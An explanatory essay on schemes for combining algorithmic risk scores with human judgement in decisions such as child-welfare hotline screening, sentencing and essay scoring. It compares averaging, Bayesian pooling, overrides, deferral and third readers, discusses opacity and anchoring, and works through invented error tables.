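# Combining algorithmic scores with human judgement in consequential decisions, and how opaque tools limit the choice of scheme

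## Who combines a score with a judgement, and what makes a tool opaque?

Officials in many fields decide cases using a score from an automated tool. The score usually estimates how likely some event is in that case. The official also has a file, an interview or a phone call to consider, and must reach one decision from all of it. A combination scheme is the rule or practice for turning the score and the official's own assessment into that decision. It may require the official to act above a certain score, or it may let the official decide how much weight the score gets. Legal scholar Katherine Strandburg's 2019 paper *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* lists pretrial detention, sentencing, child welfare, credit, employment and tax audits among the decisions for which institutions were using or considering such tools.

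Child protection illustrates the difficulty. When a teacher or relative phones the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners question the caller, check the department's records on the family, and decide whether to "screen in" the report, which can lead to an investigation, or screen it out (*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, 2021). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the records contain hundreds of data elements per referral, too many for a screener to use systematically, so the county introduced a tool that condenses them into one risk score. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, someone reads the account of the call aloud to the team, and then one worker, typically the supervisor, looks up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. A 20 means a 48 percent predicted chance that the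 agency will remove the child from home within two years, a 15 means 14 percent, and a 1 means less than half a percent. A score of 15 out of 20 sounds a good deal worse than a 14 percent chance, but the workers appear to have discussed only the scores and never the percentages.

Suppose the caller mentions that the mother's partner, the subject of several earlier reports, moved out last month, and the child's score is 17. If the old reports raised the score and the database has no record of his departure, the screener has a reason to treat the case as less serious than a 17. If the database already reflects his departure, she would be counting the same fact twice. The difficulty is overlap, the extent to which the score and the human assessment rest on the same facts. Caseworkers do reason this way. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman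 2026) drew on verbatim transcripts of their discussions and found that they explained away disagreements with the score by pointing to its heavy reliance on historical data and its lack of context, and seldom changed a decision to match it. Whether the complaint is right in a particular case depends on what went into the score, which the caseworker may have no way to check.

An agency that says it uses both a score and human judgement hasn't explained what it does when the two disagree. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) illustrates the problem with a dental school applicant. If an equation predicts that the applicant will do well and the dean's committee predicts that he will do poorly, the school still has to admit or reject him.

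### Three roles, and two kinds of criteria

The person deciding a case should rarely settle that question alone. Strandburg distinguishes three roles in institutions that decide many comparable cases, borrowing their names loosely from administrative law. Agenda setters determine what the system is for. In a democracy, the agenda setter is ultimately the public, often acting through legislatures and courts, while a bank mostly sets its own goals. Rulemakers turn those goals into criteria, and adjudicators apply the criteria to individual cases. On the hotline, the legislature that wants children protected is an agenda setter, the screener is an adjudicator, and whoever wrote Allegheny County's guidelines, which strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores, was a rulemaker. The guidelines are a combination scheme, or part of one. Each role depends on information from the others,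 since a screener must understand a criterion to apply it and a rulemaker has to find out that it is failing before fixing it.

Criteria range from rule-like to standard-like. A rule-like criterion specifies which facts count and how. One example is a blood-alcohol limit for drivers, which an officer applies by comparing a reading with a number. A standard-like criterion, such as whether a driver was in fact intoxicated, leaves the adjudicator more room to decide which circumstances are relevant and how much weight to give them. Rules make decisions more predictable, consistent and efficient, and they can incorporate technical expertise that the adjudicator lacks. Standards work better in cases that nobody foresaw. Most legal texts fall somewhere between the two and can be vague about exactly where.

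Strandburg calls automated assessment "utterly rule-like", and the description holds even when a human makes the final decision. The tool takes a fixed list of inputs and processes them by the same computation in every case, so no circumstance outside the list can alter the score, however plainly it matters. The screener is free to depart from a score of 17, but that freedom does not change how the tool produced the score. The rulemaker therefore has to decide explicitly, in advance, which criteria the tool will assess and which a person will.

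One natural objection is that machine learning, which derives its rules from large sets of past cases, draws much finer distinctions than any rule a legislature would write. Strandburg accepts this but adds that it can distinguish only among facts recorded in the data. A second objection is that a human judgement can itself be an input. Grove and Meehl note that a formula may include a clinician's rating or a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn". The standard-like judgement is then made earlier, when the nurse chooses the word, and the formula treats every "withdrawn" alike.

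### How a score is made

Tools of this sort are traditionally called actuarial risk assessments. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions* explains that "actuarial" refers to their reliance on associations, inferred from data, between an outcome and a set of risk factors. One of the earliest and easiest examples to follow comes from a study of parole in Illinois that the sociologist Ernest Burgess published in 1928. Burgess assembled 21 factors, including age, type of offence, previous offences and whether the man had held a job, and scored each man by counting the factors in his favour. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

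A modern tool has the same parts. The recorded facts about a case are its features. The outcome variable is the recorded event that the tool predicts. The training data are past cases for which both the features and the outcome are known. Burgess gave every factor the same weight, whereas a machine-learning procedure searches for the combination of features that best fits the outcomes in the training data. In the resulting model, one feature may matter only when several others are present. The model then produces a score for each new case. Some tools also have a threshold that converts the score into a recommendation, such as to investigate every case at 18 or above.

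The outcome variable matters because it is usually a stand-in for what the decision-maker wants to know. A judge deciding on pretrial release would like to know whether the defendant will commit a serious crime, but the available data may instead record arrests for any crime, which Strandburg calls a loose and biased proxy. Developers often work with what she terms "found data", collected for some other purpose, and face a trade-off between how many records an outcome has and how close it is to what matters. The hotline tool in *Better Together?* predicts removal from the home, on the reasoning that removal implies a high risk of maltreatment. But removal is also a decision by the agency, so the variable misses abuse that nobody discovered and treats mistaken removals as correct ones. Features have a similar limit, since a fact can become a feature only if someone has recorded it for many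 people. What a caller says about last month can't be used as a feature unless the clerk has a field for recording it.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Whoever sets a threshold is choosing between two kinds of error: misses, which are cases the tool should have flagged but did not, and false alarms, which are cases it flagged but should not have. If the child is in danger in 100 of 1,000 referrals, the base rate, or the share of cases in which the outcome is present, is 10 percent. Sensitivity is the share of those 100 cases that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of the other 900 that it does not flag. The figures below are invented and show one tool at two thresholds.

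| Threshold | Dangerous cases flagged | Misses | False alarms | Others left alone | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 80% | 90% |
| Lower | 90 | 10 | 180 | 720 | 90% | 80% |

Lowering the threshold finds ten more children in danger, but it also sends investigators to ninety more families whose children are not in danger. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is, which is a question for agenda setters and rulemakers because it can't be settled with statistics.

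The base rate also makes some familiar summaries misleading. At the higher threshold the tool classifies 890 of the 1,000 cases correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would get 900 right while missing every dangerous case. Even with respectable sensitivity and specificity, only 80 of the 170 flags at the higher threshold are correct, a little under half. An adjudicator who hears that the tool is "90 percent specific" would therefore be seriously mistaken to infer that a flagged family is 90 percent likely to be dangerous. If danger were present in 1 percent of referrals rather than 10, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 8 correct flags and 99 false alarms.

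### Secret tools and inscrutable ones

People call a tool opaque for several reasons, and the remedies differ. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes these reasons. The simplest is secrecy, where people may not know that a tool exists, or may know but have no access to how it works. Firms withhold the details to protect a trade secret, or because they fear that people will game the inputs. Secrecy isn't unique to machine learning, and disclosure solves it, at least for readers with the technical training to use what they receive. New York City's child-welfare agency has used a predictive score since 2018. The agency could have published the list of variables at any time, but according to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a critical feature on the agency, it took an investigation by the news outlet The Markup to reveal that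 the score draws on 279 variables and on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child.

Inscrutability survives disclosure. Selbst and Barocas define it as a situation in which the rules behind a decision are so complex, numerous and interdependent that they "defy practical inspection and resist comprehension". They trace the complexity to four properties of a model:

- whether the output changes steadily as an input changes (linearity);
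- whether it always moves in the same direction (monotonicity);
- whether it moves smoothly or in jumps (continuity);
- how many variables there are (dimensionality).

Their working test, taken from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a person can work through the model in their head and get from the inputs to the right outputs. Burgess's tally passes easily. A model with several hundred features is hard to follow even when its formula is simple, and Strandburg says "deep learning" models cannot be written out as a closed equation or a decision tree at all. Even the developers of such a model can't follow it much better than the caseworker can. A secret tool, by contrast, may be clear to the company that sells it but opaque to everyone else, including the agency that bought it.

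Selbst and Barocas distinguish both from a third property, which they call nonintuitiveness. A model may be simple enough to follow and still rest on a relationship that makes no sense to anybody, such as a link between the fruit people eat for breakfast and the shoes they will buy. An adjudicator could predict that model's output perfectly but still be unable to judge whether it is a sound basis for a decision.

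Even an inscrutable tool has a great deal about it that its makers can explain. Strandburg finds no technical barrier to disclosing any of the following:

- which criteria the tool assesses and which it leaves to people;
- the features, and the outcome variable that stands in for the real concern;
- the combination scheme that adjudicators are to follow;
- where the training data came from and whom they cover;
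- the choice of learning method, the measures of performance, and the test results.

People still cannot understand the mapping, the computation that turns the features of a case into its score, even if the developer discloses every number in it. Researchers have techniques for approximating such a mapping in simpler terms, but Strandburg is uncertain whether these can replace reading an ordinary written rule. From a list of features, the screener with the score of 17 could learn whether the tool considers who currently lives in the house, but not how far the partner's old reports had raised this family's score, which she would need to know to correct for them.

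Her predicament is part of an old dispute. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl, in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, compared experts' informal judgements with mechanical formulas and found that the formulas were almost always as good or better. He also gave the best-known example in the expert's favour. A table gives a 90 percent chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows it will rightly put the chance near zero. Meehl replied that such insights must still improve predictions on average, over many cases, and they have not often done so. Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the clinician, although in most of them the clinicians had all the formula's information and more. Recht argues that this result is close to true by definition once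 everyone works from the same data and predictions are scored by averages. That argument does not cover the broken leg, which is a fact outside the data. The 136 studies do bear on it. They suggest either that decisive private facts were rare or that clinicians also acted on many facts that were not decisive, but the totals do not show which. Glotz is also an easy case because the table is a count of past Fridays, so anyone can see that it does not account for the leg.

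## What schemes are there for combining a score with a human judgement?

Suppose a hotline agency investigates when the probability that a child is in danger is at least 0.50. For one referral, the tool's score is 0.70, while the screener, who has talked to the caller, estimates 0.40. Whether the agency investigates or closes the file depends on how it combines the two numbers. Strandburg argues that rulemakers should specify the combination scheme because different schemes can lead to very different outcomes.

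Schemes differ in what the screener contributes, which may be a probability, a yes or no, or a reason for an exception. They also differ in who can change the result once both assessments exist. In some schemes nobody can, because a formula determines the result, and the authority lies with the rulemaker who chose the formula.

### Calculating one estimate

The simplest formula is a fixed-weight average:

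combined estimate = w × tool + (1 − w) × human

A weighted average gives the tool's score the same weight, w, between 0 and 1, in every case. Equal weights give 0.55, so the agency investigates. A tool weight of 0.3 gives 0.49, so it doesn't. The decision changes when w passes one third, and the screener can influence it only through the number she enters. ETS, the company behind the TOEFL test of English, used to mark essays this way. According to *How does the TOEFL e-rater Work?*, a guide from the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources, each essay's final mark was the average of one score from a program named e-rater and one from a human rater. The guide adds that the two scores were usually the same, so averaging usually made no difference.

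The weight could also vary with the type of case, so that the screener's judgement counts for more where the tool tends to be wrong. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) models schemes of this kind. For each type of case, its formula averages the error rates of the two sources rather than their predictions. It can be used to study a scheme's accuracy, but not to work out how a screener should combine 0.70 and 0.40.

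An average always falls between the two estimates, but the right estimate can lie outside them. Suppose danger is present in only 10 percent of referrals. The screener's 0.40 is four times that base rate, so it is evidence of danger even though it falls below the agency's threshold. If she based it on the phone call, and the tool's 0.70 came from old records, the agency has two separate pieces of evidence for danger. Together they should raise the estimate above 0.70.

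Bayesian pooling, which combines calibrated estimates by the rules of probability, does this. Estimates are calibrated if they match the actual frequencies, so that danger is present in 40 percent of the referrals that the screener puts at 0.40. The basic version uses odds, which are the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger:

pooled odds = tool's odds × human's odds ÷ base-rate odds

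The division is necessary because each estimate already includes the base rate, and multiplying them counts it twice. Here the tool's odds are 2.33, the screener's are 0.67 and the base-rate odds are 0.11, so the pooled odds are 14, a probability of 0.93. Even two estimates of 0.40 would pool to 0.80 and lead to an investigation that neither source recommended. If danger were present in half of all referrals, an estimate of 0.40 would be weak evidence against danger, and 0.70 and 0.40 would pool to 0.61.

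The basic formula assumes that the two sources are independent given the truth. Among children who are in danger, a high score must not make a high human estimate any more likely, and the same must hold among children who are safe. If the sources draw on some of the same facts, this assumption can fail, and the formula then counts the shared facts twice. There is a simple correction if both sources are equally good at telling the cases apart and their evidence follows a normal distribution. It adds the logarithms of the factors by which the two sources move the odds from the base rate, then divides the sum by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the sources. At the 10 percent base rate, a correlation of 0.4 lowers the pooled estimate from 0.93 to 0.78.

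An agency would have to estimate that correlation from past cases. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that does so for people and image-recognition programs labelling 4,800 photographs, many obscured by visual noise. The model gives the person and the program each a hidden score for every possible label. It draws the two scores from a joint normal distribution, with a higher average for the true label and a correlation learned from the data. The program provides a probability for every label, while people name one label and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. The model treats these human responses as a coarse, noisy reading of their hidden scores. After learning from photographs with known labels, it estimates the most probable label for new ones. The estimated correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a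 program, compared with around 0.7 between two people.

The model's output is the final decision, and the person's confidence affects it as much as their answer does. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models, deriving their probabilities from a measure of their uncertainty about each answer. In these research uses, every training case has a known answer. A hotline often never learns whether a child in a closed case was in danger, so it would have trouble fitting the model or even checking that its screeners' confidence is calibrated.

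A third way to calculate one estimate is to make the human rating an input to the tool, as with the nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn". The developer adds the rating to the other features and trains the model on past cases that include it:

combined estimate = f(recorded features, human rating)

Training then determines how much the rating counts, which may vary between kinds of case. Nobody can calculate the new score from 0.70 and 0.40 alone, because the 0.70 came from a model without the rating and the new model may treat the other features differently. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, describe research by Ibrahim and colleagues on predicting how long operations will last, which recommended feeding in a person's adjustment instead of their full forecast. If a planner would add 30 minutes because of something that isn't in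 the records, the 30 minutes is the useful input, because a full forecast of two hours would mostly repeat what the model can already predict. The model still produces the final prediction, and it may learn to give the adjustment very little weight.

### Combining two verdicts

Other schemes need only a yes or no from the tool and from the human. At a threshold of 0.50, the tool's verdict on the referral is yes and the screener's is no. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) formally define the two obvious rules for combining such verdicts in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Under what they call diagnostic skepticism, the result is positive only if both verdicts are positive, so the agency closes the file. Under diagnostic alertness, one positive verdict is enough, so the agency investigates.

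When the human and the tool must both flag a case, either can veto a flag, and when one flag is enough, either can raise one that the other can't remove. Given the same verdicts, requiring both flags produces fewer false alarms and more misses than accepting either. Campagner and colleagues point out that requiring both may do better than the human alone when the condition is rare, and that accepting either may do better than the tool alone when it is common. Both rules ignore how strongly each opinion is held. A tool score of 0.51 has the same effect as one of 0.99, and a screener who is nearly sure the child is safe has no more influence than one who only leans that way.

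Instead of fixing the result of every disagreement in advance, a scheme can send cases where the score and the human judgement disagree to a third reader, who makes the final decision. Cases where they agree need no further review. Examination boards commonly use a third reader when two markers give an essay very different marks. Here, the third reader could be a supervisor.

The rulemaker has to define disagreement. If it means opposite verdicts, then 0.51 and 0.49 go to the supervisor, though the estimates are almost the same, while 0.95 and 0.55 do not. If it means a gap of more than 0.20, the second pair goes to her and the first does not. The referral at 0.70 and 0.40 qualifies under either definition. The rulemaker also has to decide what the supervisor sees. If she assesses the case afresh, her verdict makes a majority of two against one. If she reads the score and the screener's notes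 first, she is reviewing their opinions rather than adding a separate one.

### Three models from law

Legislatures combined exact measurements with human judgement long before machine learning, and Strandburg takes three schemes for doing so from American law. One is a binding threshold with discretion below it. The drink-driving laws of many states set a blood-alcohol limit above which the adjudicator must find that the driver was intoxicated. If the reading is below the limit, the adjudicator considers all the circumstances and may still find intoxication.

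If the hotline made its 0.50 threshold binding, a score of 0.70 would require an investigation. If it made only scores of 0.80 and above binding, the screener would decide, and on her own estimate she would close the file. The law is a familiar use of the rule that either verdict suffices, since a driver is legally intoxicated if the reading is over the limit or if the adjudicator finds intoxication. In practice, though, a rulemaker can set the binding line well above the score that would normally count as a yes, so that it applies only in the clearest cases.

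Some speed-limit laws presume that driving above the limit is unsafe unless the adjudicator finds one of a narrow range of emergencies. Under a presumption with listed exceptions, the outcome depends on the kind of reason the adjudicator has. The hotline's rule might be to investigate every referral scored at 0.50 or above unless the person named in the earlier reports has left the home. A screener whose own estimate is 0.40 may close the file if her reason is that the caller told her the person has left, but if her reason is that the caller sounded unreliable, she must investigate, however confident she is. The rulemaker decides what the exceptions are, and the adjudicator has the final say on whether one applies. This is a restricted version of the rule that both must agree. The measurement has to indicate a violation, and the human has to find none of the listed excuses.

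The third model is the federal sentencing guidelines, a set of rules for calculating a recommended range of punishment. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that treating the guidelines as completely mandatory was unconstitutional. Under the Sentencing Commission's 2018 manual, which Strandburg quotes, judges therefore had to calculate the range properly and consider it, but could weigh it against other circumstances. In an advisory scheme like this, the adjudicator makes the final decision.

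An advisory scheme has no formula, so the numbers 0.70 and 0.40 don't determine what the screener will do. She might ignore the score or adopt it. If she starts from 0.40 and moves towards 0.70, she will investigate once she has gone a third of the way, the same point at which the fixed-weight average changes its result. But she chooses the weight herself, probably without putting a number on it, and another screener may choose a different one. Two families with the same facts can then get different decisions, which is the usual drawback of a standard's flexibility.

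### Limiting how far a person can depart from the score

Between a binding score and an advisory one there are schemes that let the adjudicator change the result only in certain ways. A one-way override allows changes in a single direction:

upward only: result = the higher of tool and human

downward only: result = the lower of tool and human

If screeners may only raise the score, this one stays at 0.70 and the agency investigates. If they may only lower it, the score drops to 0.40 and the agency does not investigate. With a single threshold, an upward override gives the same results as letting either verdict suffice, and a downward override gives the same results as requiring both. But under an override, the score stands unless the screener changes it, and she can change it in only one direction. A rulemaker who thinks misses are much worse than false alarms would choose the upward override.

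Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess domestic violence cases. An officer enters answers about the case, such as whether the aggressor used a weapon or has behaved in controlling ways, and the system calculates a risk level. The officer then chooses from protective measures linked to that level, ranging from occasional discreet checks to guarding the woman's home (AlgorithmWatch, *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*). Officers can raise the calculated level. If they can't also lower it, the scheme is a one-way override. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) mentions only a general power to adjust the result on professional judgement, which would make the level advisory. VioGén also shows that schemes can overlap, since officers use their judgement both when they fill in the form and when they decide whether to adjust the result.

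With human-set bounds, the decision follows the tool within limits that a person sets. Chen and colleagues analyse an upper limit, which they write as min{tool, human cap}. In their example, a petrol station manager uses pricing software that recommends $5.10 a gallon. The station around the corner charges $4.80, and the manager believes that she can't go above $5.00, so she charges $5.00. If the software had recommended $4.90, she would have charged that. A lower limit works the same way, and a person can set both.

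The screener's cap can be higher than her best estimate. She might think 0.40 most likely but accept that the true figure could be as high as 0.65. If she sets the cap at 0.65, the score falls from 0.70 to 0.65 and the agency still investigates, because only a cap below 0.50 would change the decision. The scheme suits someone who can recognise an unreasonable answer but can't give a precise one. The tool's score is used unless it falls outside the person's bounds, in which case the nearest bound replaces it. Chen and colleagues find that a cap usually adds nothing if the tool keeps improving with more data, but it can help when the tool lacks information about competitors, uses the wrong kind of model or was trained on corrupted data.

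### Dividing the work

A rulemaker can also let the tool's output settle some cases and have a person decide the rest. The simplest version sends a case to a person whenever the score is near the threshold. If the hotline sends scores between 0.35 and 0.65 to screeners, a case that scores 0.70 is outside the band, so the agency investigates automatically and the screener may never form an opinion. If the band runs from 0.25 to 0.75, she decides the same case alone and closes the file.

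Learning to defer is a more elaborate version that Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018. A score near the middle shows that the tool is uncertain, but the human may be no better on the same case. The method therefore trains a second function alongside the predictor, which decides whether to keep each case or pass it on. With d equal to 1 when the system passes a case to a person and 0 when it keeps it, the usual training objective is to minimise the average over past cases of:

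(1 − d) × tool's error + d × (human's error + cost of human time)

Suppose the tool is wrong about 30 percent of referrals involving newborns and screeners are wrong about 20 percent. Passing those referrals to screeners reduces errors, and is worthwhile if the reduction justifies the screeners' time. If screeners were wrong about 35 percent, the system should decide those referrals itself, even though the tool is often wrong. To estimate both error rates, the developer needs records of past human decisions and outcomes. Later versions, which Chen and colleagues summarise, choose among several experts or train the predictor and the passing function together. Campagner and colleagues cite a result by De Toni and colleagues that finding a division of cases that achieves complementarity is, in general, computationally infeasible.

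Campagner and colleagues also contrast deferral with integration. Under deferral, either the screener or the tool judges each case, so their evidence is never combined, even when both would be useful. Deferral can also miss private information, because the system uses recorded facts to decide whether to defer. Professor Glotz's table gives a confident prediction that he will go to the cinema, so a system that passes on only doubtful cases would decide his case itself, and nobody who knew about his broken leg would see it.

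The current TOEFL divides cases between a program and human raters. According to the *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025), human raters score spoken and written responses when the automated scoring "lacks confidence or encounters difficulty". Certified raters also review a random sample of responses, which can reveal scoring errors that the program made with high confidence. TOEFL Resources quotes an ETS document saying that AI now manages most of the scoring while humans review a sample, and describes this as a departure from the traditional practice of having both score every response. If so, the TOEFL has moved from averaging the two scores to dividing the cases, and most test takers' answers no longer get a human score to compare with the automated one.

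The last scheme divides the criteria between the tool and the human. Each rates a different factor in every case, and a grid gives the decision for each pair of ratings. On the hotline, the tool might rate how likely harm is, and the screener how serious it would be. The grid could require an investigation when the likelihood is high and the harm would be moderate or severe, or when the likelihood is medium and the harm would be severe. If the tool's 0.70 counts as high, the agency investigates unless the screener rates the potential harm as minor. Her 0.40 isn't used, because the rulemaker assigned the likelihood rating to the tool. Whoever fills in the grid decides how the two factors trade off.

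The federal sentencing table works this way without any machine learning. One axis is a criminal history category, based on points for earlier sentences. The other is an offence level, which depends partly on the judge's findings about matters such as the defendant's role in the crime. The cell where they meet gives a range of months. Since *Booker* that range has been advisory, so federal sentencing uses one scheme to produce a recommendation and another to decide how far to follow it.

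### Why the order of assessment matters

The calculations so far assume that the screener reached 0.40 without knowing the score. Suppose instead that she sees the tool's 0.70 first and it pulls her estimate halfway towards it, to 0.55. With a tool weight of 0.3, the average rises from 0.49 to about 0.60, and the agency investigates. The tool's real influence rises from 30 to 65 percent, because it affects the average both through its own weight and through the screener's estimate. A rule that both must agree now flags the case too, and a third reader never receives it because there is no disagreement to resolve. Bayesian pooling at the 10 percent base rate gives 0.96 instead of 0.93, although nobody has learned anything new about the child.

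A score that influences the human assessment in this way acts as an anchor. Sanz Gallardo argues that this happens with VioGén, where the calculated level becomes the reference point for everything the officer considers afterwards. She cites an audit by Eticas, a foundation that examines algorithms, which found that officers kept the calculated level in 95 percent of assessments. The figure is consistent with anchoring but doesn't prove it, because officers may have agreed with most of the levels. It is impossible to tell unless officers record their own view before they see the calculated level.

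In the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analyse, each clinician made a diagnosis unaided, then saw the AI's output, and then made a final decision. The studies recorded both diagnoses, so we can see how they changed. In the study of knee scans, the AI was right in 284 readings that radiologists had initially got wrong, and the radiologists switched to the right answer in 46 of them. If they had seen the AI's output first, there would be no record of their initial errors.

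A rulemaker who wants a formula to combine independent assessments should therefore have the adjudicator record hers before she sees the score, and use that figure in the formula. The team in the Better Together experiment heard the account of the call before anyone looked up the score, but hearing the facts first is a weaker safeguard than writing down a judgement. Bounds should also be set before the score is seen, because someone who sets a cap afterwards can choose whatever cap produces the decision she wants, which turns the cap into a downward override. In an advisory scheme the adjudicator has to see the score to weigh it, but the rulemaker can ask her for a provisional judgement first.

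Recording the human view first doesn't remove its overlap with the score. The people and programs in the Steyvers study worked separately, but their assessments were still correlated because they looked at the same photographs. A screener's and a tool's assessments are correlated for the same reason when both draw on the same records.

The table applies the schemes to the referral with a tool score of 0.70, an independent human estimate of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.50.

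| Scheme | Rule | Result | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight average | w × tool + (1 − w) × human | Flag at equal weights (0.55); no flag at w = 0.3 (0.49) | Formula |
| Bayesian pooling | Multiply the odds, divide by the base-rate odds, correct for overlap | Flag at a 10 percent base rate (0.93 if independent) | Formula |
| Human rating as input | Model trained on the features and the rating | Depends on the trained model | Model |
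| Both must agree | Flag if tool and human both say yes | No flag | Neither; each can veto a flag |
| Either suffices | Flag if tool or human says yes | Flag | Neither; each can raise a flag |
| Third reader | Agreement stands; disagreement goes to another person | Third reader decides | Third reader, in disagreements |
| Binding threshold, discretion below | Flag at or above the line; adjudicator decides below it | Flag if the line is 0.50; no flag if it is 0.80 | Rule above the line, adjudicator below |
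| Presumption with exceptions | Follow the score unless a listed exception applies | Flag, unless an exception applies | Adjudicator, within the list |
| Advisory score | Adjudicator weighs the score with everything else | Depends on the adjudicator | Adjudicator |
| One-way override | Higher of the two, or lower of the two | Flag if upward only; no flag if downward only | Adjudicator, in one direction |
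| Human-set bounds | Keep the score within a human floor and cap | Flag with a cap of 0.65; no flag with a cap below 0.50 | Tool within the bounds, human outside them |
| Division of cases | Tool settles some cases and passes on the rest | Flag if the tool keeps the case; no flag if the screener gets it | Whichever receives the case |
| Division of criteria | Grid joins the tool's rating of one factor with the human's rating of another | Depends on the human's rating of the other factor | Grid |

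## How much can the choice of scheme change the outcome?

A rulemaker needs to know how many decisions the choice of scheme would change across a whole caseload, and in which direction. Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 referrals and the child is in danger in 200 of them, a base rate of 20 percent. The screeners, working without the tool, have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80. The tool is better on both measures, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85. These figures are invented.

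### A thousand referrals

Working alone, the screeners flag 140 of the 200 children in danger (70 percent) and miss 60. They also flag 160 of the 800 safe children (20 percent), for a total of 300 flags and 220 errors. The tool alone flags 160 of the children in danger, misses 40 and wrongly flags 120 safe children, for a total of 280 flags and 160 errors.

The results of combining the algorithm's and the human's judgements depend on how often both flag the same children. We first assume that their errors are independent, both among children in danger and among safe children.

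If both must agree, the agency flags 0.70 × 0.80 = 56 percent of the children in danger, or 112 children, and misses the other 88. It also flags 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 percent of the safe children, or 24. The total is 136 flags and 88 + 24 = 112 errors.

If a flag from either source is enough, the agency misses a child in danger only when both sources miss that child. This happens in 0.30 × 0.20 = 6 percent of the dangerous cases, so the agency misses 12 and flags 188. It leaves a safe child alone only when neither source flags the child, which happens in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68 percent of the safe cases, so it raises 256 false alarms. In total, it flags 444 children and makes 268 errors.

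| Rule | Flags | In danger and flagged | Misses | False alarms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners alone | 300 | 140 | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Tool alone | 280 | 160 | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 136 | 112 | 88 | 24 | 112 |
| Either suffices, independent errors | 444 | 188 | 12 | 256 | 268 |
| Both must agree, correlated errors | 210 | 130 | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Either suffices, correlated errors | 370 | 170 | 30 | 200 | 230 |

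With the same screeners, tool and families, one rule sends investigators to 136 homes and the other to 444. The first rule makes 48 fewer errors than the tool alone, because the screeners clear 96 of the tool's 120 false alarms while wrongly clearing 48 of the 160 children it correctly flagged. But it misses more than twice as many children in danger as the tool does. Comparing the error column alone isn't enough to choose the best rule, since investigating nobody would produce only 200 errors.

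### When both make the same mistakes

Given the overlap between screeners and tools, independence is a generous assumption. Campagner and colleagues use it as a baseline but call it an idealised setting that may not hold in many real deployments.

Suppose instead that the two sources' flags coincide for 65 percent of the children in danger and 10 percent of the rest, while each source is exactly as accurate as before. If both must agree, the agency flags 130 children in danger and 80 who are safe. That is 210 flags and 150 errors, counting the 70 children in danger it misses. If one flag is enough, the agency flags 0.70 + 0.80 − 0.65 = 85 percent of the children in danger, or 170, and 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 25 percent of the others, or 200. That is 370 flags and 230 errors, including 30 missed children.

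Requiring both now produces only 10 fewer errors than using the tool alone, down from 48. The screeners now clear only 40 of the tool's 120 false alarms, because they were suspicious of the other 80 families too, and they still wrongly clear 30 of the children it correctly flagged. Letting either suffice produces 38 fewer errors than before. The errors under the two rules always add up to 380, the sum of the screeners' errors and the tool's, so any errors that correlation adds under one rule are matched by an equal reduction under the other.

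### Base rates and the cost of a miss

The two rules give different results only when the screener and the tool disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 308 of the 1,000 referrals, and the child is in danger in 76 of those. All 308 files are closed if both must flag a referral, and all 308 are investigated if either flag is enough. Closing them produces fewer total errors, with 76 misses instead of 232 false alarms.

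At another base rate the answer could be different. The sources disagree about 38 percent of the children in danger and 29 percent of the others. If b is the base rate, letting either suffice makes fewer errors when

0.38 × b > 0.29 × (1 − b)

which is true once b exceeds about 43 percent. With the correlated errors the break-even point is almost the same.

The inequality treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which few child-protection agencies would accept. At the 20 percent base rate, letting either suffice beats requiring both to agree once a miss counts as more than 232 ÷ 76, or about three, false alarms. However, the tool alone does better than both rules at that point. It overtakes requiring both to agree when a miss counts as two false alarms, and letting either suffice overtakes the tool only at about five. With correlated errors, the tool alone is best from about 1.3 to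 8. A rulemaker who compares only the two combinations could easily overlook the option of using the tool alone.

Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares a "polyarchy", where a project goes ahead if either of two reviewers approves it, with a "hierarchy", where both must. If each reviewer independently approves a project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². If each approves 70 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones, the polyarchy accepts 91 percent of good projects and 36 percent of bad ones, while the hierarchy accepts 49 percent and 4 percent. Which organisation earns more depends on how common good projects are, how much they gain and how much bad ones lose. Their 1988 paper, *Committees, Hierarchies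 and Polyarchies*, extends the point to committees of a fixed size, where requiring more members to agree reduces wrong approvals only by increasing wrong rejections.

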